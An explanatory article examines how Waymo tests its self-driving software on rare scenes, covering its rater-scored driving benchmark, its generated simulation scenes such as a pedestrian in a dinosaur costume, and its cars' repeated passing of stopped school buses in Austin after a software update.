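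Waymo's engineers found the scenes with the automatic search and human review described earlier, and sorted them into eleven types, including construction, cut-ins by other vehicles, special vehicles and debris. Intersections, debris and pedestrians account for the largest shares. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official rules, states that such events make up less than 0.003% of daily driving. The paper gives a figure ten times higher, 0.03%, and its mileage counts fit the higher figure.

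Waymo has not said how many runs include unusually dressed people. The closest selection rule covers uniformed people directing traffic. The rules page mentions construction zones during marathons, where a few runners might be in costume. The sample clips on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a fallen scooter.

Rating the alternative paths takes several steps:

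1. Human raters watch the run and pick the moment when the car has to make an important decision.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. Raters choose three, including at least one good one, and view each against what the other road users actually did.
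4. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults combine.

The raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react. The model also receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, so the initial braking may reveal part of the answer. A model could then score well without detecting the pedestrian.

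### How the rater score works

The score compares the model's planned position with each rated path three and five seconds ahead. Around each path is a rectangle within which the plan earns the full rating. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, the plan may be up to 4 metres too far forward or back and 1 metre to either side at three seconds. At five seconds, the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. Outside the rectangle, the score falls quickly:

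score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the lengthwise or sideways error divided by its limit, whichever ratio is larger. Suppose a car starts at 6.2 metres per second, where the limits are three-quarters of their full size, and the best path has a rating of 10. At three seconds the plan is 2 metres too far forward, inside the limit of 3, so it scores 10. At five seconds it is 8.1 metres too far forward and the limit is 5.4, so d is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2. The average of the two scores is 6.6.

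The paper uses the highest score from the three rated paths, whereas the official rules use the score from the nearest path. Waymo then averages the runs within each of the eleven types, and averages the eleven results.

The lengthwise limits are generous because distance estimates from cameras are poor. Suppose raters give a score of 10 to a path on which a car travelling at 25 mph stops 3 metres short of a person. A plan that puts the car 3.5 metres farther along at three seconds and 7 metres farther at five seconds can also earn 10, although it passes through the spot where the person is standing.

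The score also has a minimum of 4. *GGDriver* (2026), which describes a model tested on the dataset, gives the range as 4 to 10. A plan that would run someone over can therefore score the same as a sensible plan that no rater considered.

Xu and colleagues still had good reasons to replace the usual measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took. Several paths can be safe, and a model that swerves left round a fallen scooter shouldn't lose points because the recorded car went right. One entry, WayNet, had among the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most.

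Xu and colleagues later drove the rated paths in a simulator where other road users could react. The raters' favourite path was also the best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the distance measure. This supports the raters' judgement but doesn't test the generous limits, because the simulated car followed the rated paths themselves rather than a model's approximation of them.

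### The leading entries in 2026

Poutine, the best of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.986. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) report 8.135 and list 8.079 as the best earlier published result. Their system uses Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. This reasoning is often wrong, and even correct reasoning can lead to a bad plan. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and added a controller that sets, at each of ten steps, how strongly the reasoning influences the path.

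A score of 8.1 is hard to interpret as a level of safety. Even a perfect model would score less than 10, because the best path in some runs is rated only about 6. A model that matched a path rated 9 in 83% of runs and received the minimum in the rest would score 8.15. A model that was slightly imperfect in every run could get the same score, so readers can't tell the two apart from the overall score alone.

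### The selector decides what is rare

Each of these collections reflects how it was built. nuScenes can reveal poor detection of police officers because it has a category for them. Waymo applies its rules to automatic labels, so it can easily miss a person whom the labelling software did not detect. The prediction model that suggests alternative paths also relies on those detections. Human raters can see such a person in the video, but they can only choose among the paths offered. Waymo requires at least one path with a good rating. If it discards runs without one, it removes some of the hardest scenes.

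To show that Waymo's scenes are unusual, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. The top tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset as a whole scored well above the others. But Waymo had also used Gemini to search for some of the scenes, so the scores partly reflect Gemini's own criteria for rarity. Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of bias by counting keywords in the fleet's own images.

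It would help if someone independent chose the test scenes. Researchers could ask wheelchair users, road workers or crossing guards which encounters worry them, then stage those encounters or search for examples of them.

### When a test becomes training data

Waymo published the raters' scores for the validation runs so that researchers could check their models before submitting them. Some researchers now use those scores for training. The model in *DriveMA* (2026), which scored 8.079, was trained by reinforcement learning on all 479 rated runs, with the rater score as the reward. Seo and Joa train their controller on 120 of the rated runs and keep 358 for comparisons. The final ranking uses separate runs, so neither approach invalidates the test. But a model trained on the scores can also learn quirks of the scoring, such as the wide lengthwise limits, and because the minimum score is 4,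 a poor plan and a catastrophic one can earn the same reward.

To protect the test runs, Waymo withholds their last eight seconds and their ratings, and limits teams to six submissions every 30 days, which still allows about 70 a year. Suppose a team submits 72 equally good versions whose scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best score will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, a gain of almost 0.05 without any real improvement. The gap between the two leading entries is only slightly larger, at 0.056. There is no sign that either team gained its score this way, and Seo and Joa chose their final version using the validation runs.

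The long-tailed detection test is less protected against tuning on the test data. Some nuScenes labels are secret, but the official scoring covers only the ten standard categories, so researchers have to measure the rare ones on validation scenes whose labels are public. Ma and colleagues adjust two settings for each category on "a validation set" and report results on the official validation set. If both sets contain the same recordings, the reported scores are somewhat too high, especially for categories with few examples. Test images can also leak into training with CODA, which reuses images from other public datasets, so anyone who trains on those datasets has to remove the overlap first.

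### Small samples behind precise scores

Seo and Joa report their result to six decimal places, but the test averages only about 137 runs per scene type. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin is about ±0.33 for pedestrian scenes and about ±0.10 for the overall score. The overall margin is nearly twice the first entry's lead over the second. All entries are tested on the same runs, so a direct comparison between them is more precise than these margins suggest, but the published ranking gives no margins.

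A single person with a rare appearance has almost no effect on the overall score. If one of 137 pedestrian runs contains someone in a dinosaur costume, and a model's score on that run falls from 10 to 4, the overall score drops by 6 ÷ 137 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.004. A developer would have to examine that run separately to notice the failure. As with wheelchair users, reliably measuring how often a model detects costumed people would take roughly a hundred or more different people, and none of these test sets is known to contain that many.

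### Private test sets

Companies have far more material than they release but say little about how they test with it. Xu and colleagues used an internal Waymo test set, with scenes similar to the public ones, to check that the rater score rises when a model improves. Training the baseline model on the new dataset raised its score on this internal set from 7.14 to 7.22, and using several cameras and choosing among several sampled plans raised it to 7.39. Waymo has not published the set's size, how often engineers may use it or how the company keeps it separate from training data.

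As with the children at Google's parade, the same costume should not appear in both the training data and the test data. This is harder to ensure with fleet recordings, because two taxis may pass the same person a minute apart. Splitting the data by date and place prevents most of this overlap. In Waymo's public dataset, some cities appear only in the test runs, so the test also covers how well models perform on unfamiliar streets.

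A private test set can also influence training even if no one copies its recordings into the training data. When a detector fails on a test scene, engineers train it on similar scenes. Its next test result improves, but that result no longer shows how the detector handles cases that nobody has investigated. The company therefore needs new test recordings that its engineers have not examined, but rare examples are scarce, and those kept for testing can't be used for training.

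## Generated scenes: Waymo's simulated pedestrian in a dinosaur costume

Developers can also generate rare examples when they have too few real ones. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model whose simulated scenes respond to the simulated car's actions. Waymo's published examples include an elephant, a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

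Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. A simulator trained only on fleet recordings is limited to what the fleet has encountered, whereas Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. Those videos probably include far more dinosaur costumes than Waymo's cars have passed. But they only show how a costume looks to a camera, and lidar recordings of people in costume are rare.

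### From general video to matching camera and lidar data

Waymo says it used specialised post-training, meaning further training on narrower data, to turn what Genie 3 had learned from flat video into 3D lidar data for its own sensors. It has not described the steps. Nvidia has done so for a similar system. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the team starts with a general video model trained on tens of millions of clips and adapts it as follows:

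1. They continue the training on 3.6 million driving clips of 20 seconds each, about 20,000 hours, so that the model produces the view from a car.
2. They draw the scene's layout in 3D, with boxes for road users and lines for lanes and road edges, and project the drawing into the camera's view. An added network learns to make the generated video follow the drawing, while the main model stays fixed.
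3. Another model expands the front camera's video into as many as six matching views.
4. A further model generates lidar data from the camera images or from the layout.
5. A vision-language model discards videos of poor quality.

For the fourth step, they convert each lidar scan into a range map, a picture in which every pixel stores a distance. A point at position (x, y, z) relative to the sensor becomes

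r = √(x² + y² + z²), φ = arctan(y ÷ x), θ = arcsin(z ÷ r)

Suppose a laser pulse hits a dinosaur costume 20 metres ahead, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre below the sensor. The point is 20.05 metres away, 2.9 degrees to the left and 2.9 degrees down. The two angles determine which pixel stores the distance, 20.05. Converting every point this way turns the lidar scan into an image that a model designed for pictures can process. The conversion has to allow for the car's own movement, because a full scan takes about 0.1 seconds and a car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres in that time.

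*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with seven cameras and a lidar branch attached to the camera model. In such designs, the lidar data can follow the generated picture closely and still be wrong about the costume. The lidar model learned from ordinary driving how pictures relate to distances, so it has to extrapolate from coats, cars and hedges to how inflated nylon reflects a laser. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes part of the gap between older simulators and reality to the fact that they ignored the surface's reflectivity and the angle at which the beam strikes it. A trained generator can learn both effects for common materials, but it has few examples of rare ones.

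Waymo notes that the longer a simulation runs, the harder it is to keep the quality stable, and it has built a more efficient version for long scenes. The problem persists in Genie 4, a newer model that Google released in October 2026. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026). If a simulated dinosaur costume lost its tail halfway across the road, a tracking error might come from the generator rather than the car.

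### Controlling the scene

Engineers control Waymo's model through driving input, layout and text. To test a person in a dinosaur costume stepping off the kerb at dusk, they could use the layout control to place a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and set her path across the lane, then describe the costume and evening light in a text prompt. The driving control feeds the car's braking and steering back into the simulation, so if the car slows down, the next images show her farther away than if it had kept its speed.

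A log replay lacks that feedback. Some simulators rebuild a recorded scene in 3D so the car can leave its original route, but the picture breaks down when the car strays too far, because the recording contains no data for the new view. Rebuilding people is also harder than rebuilding cars. *UniSim* (2023) describes a simulator from the self-driving developer Waabi that renders recorded scenes for both camera and lidar. The paper leaves road users with moving limbs to future work.

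Waymo's model can also convert dashcam or phone video into matching camera and lidar data. The company says this gives the most realistic results because the simulation starts from actual footage. Converting video may be the best way to simulate costumes, since a parent's Halloween video shows a real child walking in a real costume, though the lidar data would still be generated.

### Testing the car and training the detector

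Engineers can test the driving software on a generated scene, checking whether the car detects and avoids the pedestrian. They can also use the scene as training data, taking the labels from its layout.

Waymo uses its simulator for both training and testing. Google DeepMind's post about the new model, which Gizmodo (2026) reproduces, says the environments are meant "to train autonomous vehicles", and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes their purpose similarly. But "train" could refer to reinforcement learning, in which the software practises driving and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo has not said whether it also trains its detector on generated scenes of people in costumes.

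An unrealistic generated picture can still be useful for training, and engineers can check whether it helped by testing the retrained detector on recordings of real people. When the generated scene is itself the test, engineers can't tell from the result whether the scene was realistic. Using the same generator for both training and testing is riskier still, because the detector may learn the generator's version of a costume and then pass a test that contains the same version.

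### Measured gains from generated pedestrians

Two recent studies added artificial pedestrians to real training data and tested the detector on real recordings. Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues inserted computer-modelled people into the Cityscapes street photographs (*Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They used depth measurements to find free ground, rendered each figure with the original camera's settings, and adjusted the lighting with a trained network.

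Networks of this kind can erase the inserted people, because removing them makes the picture more like the originals. The label then marks a pedestrian where the picture shows only empty pavement. The team prevented this by using one network to evaluate only the pedestrians and another to evaluate the rest of the picture. A generator could similarly distort a costume by making it look more like ordinary clothing.

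Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, generated many faces for a single 3D figure and placed the resulting pedestrians in simulated streets. They trained camera and lidar detectors on real frames alone and on real and simulated frames together. The table shows average precision (AP) at 50% overlap, with the largest number of simulated frames tested. For Cityscapes, the model had to outline each person instead of drawing a box.

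| Study | Sensor | Real test data | AP, real training data only | AP, artificial pedestrians added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savkin and colleagues | Camera | Cityscapes | 0.677 | 0.742 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | Camera | KITTI | 0.880 | 0.917 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | Camera | BDD100K | 0.673 | 0.700 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | Lidar | KITTI | 0.480 | 0.452 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | Lidar | A2D2 | 0.344 | 0.275 |

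The camera detectors improved, but the lidar detectors got worse. Bhowmick and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between the simulated and real scans in sensor geometry and point density. This is a reason for caution about training a taxi's detector on generated costumes, although the simulated lidar was not Waymo's. The lidar results are also uncertain. In a separate experiment in the same paper, AP on KITTI was only 0.130 after training on 6,000 real frames, which is hard to reconcile with 0.480 after training on 4,000.

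The new faces probably did not cause the camera gains. At 20 metres, a face is only about ten pixels wide in many car cameras, and there was no comparison group in which all the simulated pedestrians had the same face. The detectors may simply have benefited from more pictures of people, and real pictures would probably have helped more. On BDD100K, 2,000 extra real frames raised AP from 0.673 to 0.687, while 6,000 simulated frames raised it to 0.700, so each real frame helped roughly one and a half times as much as a simulated one. But replacing half of 8,000 real frames with simulated ones lowered AP from 0.687 to 0.549. The team trained only one model for each mixture, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

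Other studies report gains for road users in general. *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) used recordings from roadside sensors to generate views from a car's position. Adding half as many generated frames as real ones raised the average AP over six categories by 0.033 or 0.034 for each of three detectors. *HorizonForge* (2026) describes a tool that inserts vehicles into real scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Adding the edited frames to the training data raised AP from 0.053 to 0.064, a relative gain of 19%, but the detector was still very poor. Nvidia's team also reports better object detection, especially in challenging scenes.

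The work closest to costumes is *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), which used text prompts to generate pedestrians with attributes that were under-represented in the training data. However, its model lists the attributes of a person in a picture and does not have to find people on a road.

None of these studies trained a detector on generated costumes and tested it on real ones. A good experiment would train two detectors on the same real recordings, then add generated people in costumes to the first detector's training data and an equal number in ordinary clothes to the second's. If only the first got better at detecting real people in costumes, the costumes would explain the improvement. If both improved equally, the extra pictures of people would be enough to explain it.

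### When two models agree with each other

A generated test relies on the simulated costume looking the same to the sensors as a real one would. Koopman doubts that developers can know this. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate world models.

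Suppose the detector finds 99 of 100 generated pedestrians in costumes. Engineers then stage all 100 scenes with real people and discover that the detector gives a different result in 20 of them. It missed only one generated pedestrian, so in at least 19 of those 20 scenes it must have found the generated pedestrian and missed the real one. Its detection rate for real people in costumes is therefore between 79% and 81%, which the engineers could not have learned from the generated scenes alone.

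Waymo says that its driving software, its simulator and the Critic, which judges the driving, all draw on the same foundation model. Sharing one model speeds up development, and improvements in one part can carry over to the others. But a gap in that model's training may affect all three, so they are more likely than separately built models to make the same mistake about a costume. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software would be "grading its own homework". The Critic can detect that the car came too close to the simulated pedestrian, but that doesn't show that the simulated lidar returns from her costume were realistic.

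The objection is weaker for tests of driving decisions. If engineers tell the software that a pedestrian is stepping into the road 30 metres ahead, they can test whether it brakes in time, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning and control but unsuitable for perception, because simulated materials, reflections and sensor behaviour differ from reality.

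A failure on a generated scene is more informative than a pass, as with a crash replay. The failure may come from a flaw in the picture, but engineers can investigate by looking for a similar person in the fleet's recordings or by staging the scene.

### Comparing generated scenes with recorded ones

The most direct reply to Koopman is to generate a copy of a scene the cars have already recorded and compare the two. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at Waymo in *Drive&Gen*, using an earlier video generator. They gave the generator the positions of the road and road users from real recordings, then ran the same planning model on the real and generated videos.

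The planner proposed ten paths for each version. The team measured the distance between the two sets of paths as

D = ½ × (average distance from each real-video path to the nearest generated-video path + the same average in the other direction)

They then shuffled the 20 paths into two random groups 1,000 times and calculated the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger distance than the original grouping, they concluded that the planner had reacted differently to the generated video. They found no such difference in 69.6% of scenes. A perfect generator would score 95%, because the test would wrongly show a difference in 5% of scenes.

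The score is limited evidence, because 55.3% of scenes still passed when the team withheld the positions of other road users and the generator put them in the wrong places. In many of those scenes, the other road users probably did not affect the car's path, and ten paths may be too few to reveal a small difference. A scene might also pass because the planner ignored a costumed pedestrian in both videos.

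The same experiment shows why realistic pictures are not enough. Videos made without the correct positions had road users in the wrong places, but they scored slightly better on a standard measure of video realism (39.0 versus 39.9, where lower is better).

Wang and colleagues also used the generated videos for training. Extra training on real videos alone reduced the planner's average path error over five seconds from 0.755 to 0.747. When they used a million generated videos for the first half of that extra training, the error fell to 0.733. At night, where real examples are scarcer, it was 0.710 instead of 0.733. These modest gains were measured on real driving. But the generated videos included no lidar and were only 128 pixels square, so a pedestrian 30 metres away would be perhaps ten pixels tall. The team cautions that its comparison does not assess physical realism or road safety.

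Waabi is the other developer with a published figure. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that its simulator had a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired tests of whether a vehicle drives the same way in simulation and in reality. Like a detector's overall detection rate, this score is an average, so it could stay this high even if the simulator got every costume wrong.

To check a generated costume against a real one, engineers could start with Waymo's 2019 footage of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes in Arizona. They could generate one of those scenes from its layout and a text prompt, then compare the number and spread of the lidar points and the strength of the returns. If the real costume returned 180 points and the generated one 260, the simulated test would probably be too easy.

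### Changing one feature, then confirming on a track

Engineers can also start with a real recording and change only one thing. *SceneCrafter* (2025) describes an editor that alters the weather, the time of day or individual road users in scenes filmed by several cameras, while keeping the layout and geometry consistent. Wang and colleagues used their generator similarly and found that, with the traffic unchanged, the planner's error rose from 0.858 in dry weather to 0.874 in rain. The effect of rain or darkness is harder to isolate in unedited recordings, because traffic changes with the conditions too.

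Applied to clothing, this would be a cheaper version of the track tests that dressed the same mannequin in different outfits. Engineers could take a recorded pedestrian whom the detector finds easily and edit her into a dinosaur costume. As a control, they should use the same tool to give her a different coat. If the detector missed her in both versions, the editing would be the likely cause. If it missed her only in the costume, the costume would be a better explanation. The method works less well for lidar, because an inflatable costume changes the person's shape and the editing tool has to invent the new surface.

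Track tests avoid that difficulty because the costume and the sensors are real. Waymo already has a site and staff for staging such encounters, and generated scenes could help it choose which ones to stage. Engineers might generate thousands of costumes, pick those the detector barely recognised and a random sample of the rest, and have people wear the nearest real equivalents. If 30 randomly chosen costumes all gave the same result on the track as in simulation, the two could still disagree on as many as 9.5% of costumes, at 95% confidence. So even if the detection rate on generated costumes were 99%, the rate on real ones could be as low as about 89.5%. That is still much stronger evidence than simulation alone provides.

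Nobody can safely stage a tornado, and an elephant would probably be hard to direct in a test. But a car parked at a safari park could record real lidar data from an elephant, which would at least show whether the generated elephant has the right shape and reflectivity.

### What Waymo has published about the effect

Waymo has released video clips, interactive lidar views and a description of the controls. The caption on the dinosaur clip identifies the scene but omits how the detector labeled the pedestrian, how far away it first detected her and how the car responded. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars have never seen* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

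Later that month, Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks showed its model had "the highest level of realism to date", but did not give the figures. It also cited its safety record over 127 million miles without a human driver, including far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers have. That record covers the whole system on the roads where it operates, so it cannot show how much generated scenes contributed. It also includes too few people in costumes to provide much evidence of how the system handles them.

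Waymo uses more than simulation to decide when to release software. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, and Waymo says that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations might not capture. The most useful additional evidence would be the detector's results on real people in costumes before and after Waymo began using generated examples.

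## School buses and people directing traffic: what happened after Waymo's software fixes

Waymo has not published before-and-after results for people in costumes, but outsiders have counted how often its taxis drive past school buses while children are getting on or off. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, have recorded this both before and after Waymo updated its software to prevent it. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, and one crashed after losing sight of an officer who had signalled it to stop.

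These failures have more to do with buses, signals and gestures than with clothing, but they are the best public evidence of how well repeated fixes work. Cameras on the buses can record the cars' errors even when the cars don't detect them, and Waymo had to explain its fixes to regulators.

### Passes before and after the update

Drivers in all 50 US states must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side, is extended. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to issue tickets. The bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The police did not find Waymo cars passing stopped buses until they reviewed the video after an incident in Atlanta, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving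 vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Most of the dates in the table come from three documents, and the rest from news reports. Waymo described the fault and its remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin ISD counted the early passes in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) covers a pass in January 2026.

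| Date | Event | Austin total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Atlanta's school district records its first pass | – |
| August 2025 | Austin's passes begin in the first week of classes | – |
| 20 August | Waymo issues the software release it later blames; most cars receive it in mid-September | – |
| 22 September | A car in Atlanta drives round a bus that is letting students off | – |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | – |
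| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent update | – |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates its fleet in stages | – |
| 20 November | Austin's district writes to Waymo | 19 |
| 1 December | First known pass in Austin after the update | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a safety recall for 3,067 cars | 20 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more passes | 23 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more passes | 25 |
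| Mid-January | Waymo says it has collected data on bus lights with the district | 25 |
| 23 January | NTSB opens an investigation | 25 |
| 25 March | Another pass | 26 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the update worked | – |

Five of the first 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. That cannot explain the pass on 1 December, after the rollout had finished. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

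The district calculated an average of 1.5 passes a week up to November. Six more followed in the eight weeks to 14 January, about half the earlier rate, but holidays and chance could explain the drop. If three of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight passes, and there would be a 31% chance of six or fewer. The improvement is much clearer after that. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets in early March, Talk1370 (2026) reported the pass on 25 March, and Waymo says it has had no citations since that month. Whatever solved most of the problem in Austin therefore probably came after the November update, and Waymo has not said what it was.

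NHTSA's figures look less favourable. Its new inquiry, called a recall query, covers 2,895 cars, and the agency says more than half of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency treats the total as confidential. The publicly known cases are 25 passes before the end of the rollout (19 in Austin and six in Atlanta) and about ten after it (seven in Austin and three in Atlanta). If NHTSA counted all 25 earlier passes, it must know of at least 26 later ones, most of them unpublished. But it may have counted differently, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

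Most of the passes can also come after the update even if the update made them less frequent. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed one bus a week for the nine weeks before the rollout ended, then one every five weeks for the next 50. There would be nine passes before and ten after, even though the rate had fallen by 80%. NHTSA has not found that the update failed, and the published numbers are not enough to show whether it did.

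### A car that recognised the bus and drove on

Waymo attributes the fault to a bad decision, not a missed detection. According to its recall report, the error developed as follows:

1. The car detects the bus and slows or stops for it.
2. Another part of the software tries to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses.
3. The software predicts what the bus or another priority vehicle intends to do, and wrongly concludes that the waiting car is in its way.
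4. The car moves off to clear the road, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature for priority vehicles was older than the August release, and Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before. The behaviour began as a side effect of that release, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo responded by making the software prioritise staying still for a school bus over clearing the way.

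This explanation cannot account for every pass. Atlanta's cases began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but the release that Waymo blames came three months later. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 passes either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's analysis.

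NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, in which a Waymo car approached the right side of a school bus from a side street. The stop arm was on the left, so the bus probably hid it at first. The car stopped anyway, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued past the stop arm. It had evidently recognised some reason to stop, but did not treat it as a reason to stay stopped until the bus was ready to leave.

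On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

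The question suggests that the software could not identify the lights with confidence, or that Waymo required a person to confirm them. Flashing lights are harder to recognise than steady ones because any single picture may show them dark. If a strobing lamp is lit 20% of the time and the camera takes pictures at random moments, the chance that five in a row all show it dark is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The software has to combine images over a longer period, and different buses flash in different patterns. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Like Google's costume parade, this collection was staged to address a known weakness. Waymo has not released its size or results.

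### How a fix reaches the cars

Waymo took eight weeks to get from its first known case of the fault, on 22 September, to a fully updated fleet. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and traced the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee chose a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it six days later, after what Waymo calls "successful validation". The company has not described that validation, but developers generally release a fix in these stages:

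1. Engineers change the rule that caused the fault, or add examples to the training data and retrain the model.
2. They run regression tests, which replay saved scenes to check that the new version still handles situations that earlier versions got right.
3. They run simulated variations of those scenes.
4. They install the new version on a few cars first and add more if nothing goes wrong.
5. They monitor the fleet and can return to the old version if they find a new fault.

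The total score on a regression test can hide new faults. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 10,000 saved scenes and the new one fails 40. The new version may have fixed 25 of the old failures and introduced 15 new ones, so engineers have to compare the two versions scene by scene. They also have to run each scene long enough, because a test that ends five seconds after the car stops for a bus would miss a fault that makes the car drive off too soon, after ten seconds. Waymo has not explained why its tests missed the side effect of the August release.

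A staged rollout can reveal common faults within days, but it takes much longer to show that a rare one is gone. Waymo's rollout took 12 days. If Waymo had updated a tenth of its Austin cars first, those cars would have passed about 0.15 stopped school buses a week on the old software, so engineers would have needed 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 weeks without a pass to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all.

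Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known case without a citation, but monitoring that relies on the car's records can still miss errors. A log of the January pass might show only a proper stop, a question and a clear answer. Someone would have to review the video or hear from the school district to learn that the answer was wrong.

### Why the passes continued

The fix, as Waymo describes it, applies to a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The new priority has no effect if the software fails to recognise those signals or a remote assistant tells it that they are off, so the fix can work as designed and still not address those causes.

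Even if the driving software were perfect, remote assistants would still make mistakes. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week and ask for help with 5% of them. If assistants wrongly let the car go in one of every 200 answers, they would cause about three illegal passes a month. More training pictures could reduce the number of questions but not the assistants' error rate. Waymo could ask a second assistant to confirm any "No", although two people who watch the same unclear video may make the same mistake. NHTSA had seen this risk and, almost six weeks before the January pass, asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain when a remote assistant could clear a car to pass a stopped school bus.

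A broader rule would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. Waymo could make its cars wait beside every stationary school bus until the bus moves. This would work at a bus stop, but a car might wait all afternoon behind an empty parked bus. If that happened in 1% of 3,000 weekly encounters, it would block 30 streets a week. Blocking traffic is also a hazard. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that emergency officials in San Francisco had complained that robotaxis repeatedly obstructed their vehicles. A feature that moves the car out of a priority vehicle's way addresses that complaint, but it also sent cars past stopped school buses.

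Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, notes that Waymo had also begun to reprogramme its cars to drive less passively. Waymo's filing does not mention this change, and nobody has published evidence connecting it to the cars passing school buses.

### Waymo's defence and the district's reply

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company had acted quickly and its November update had improved its cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". He also cited the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, and said that deciding on a recall was part of holding high standards. Waymo has stressed that none of the passes led to a collision, and told reporters that its cars had "proceeded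 cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle".

The district's letter describes a more alarming pass, in which a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The car passed the bus and went through a crosswalk and a junction where every other vehicle had stopped. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a child can be in the road without being in the car's path. But the law requires drivers to wait partly because another child may step out from behind the bus, where neither cameras nor lidar can detect her.

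The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it had a more thorough fix. Waymo refused, and Sneed said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. NHTSA then emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall, but the cars kept running at school times.

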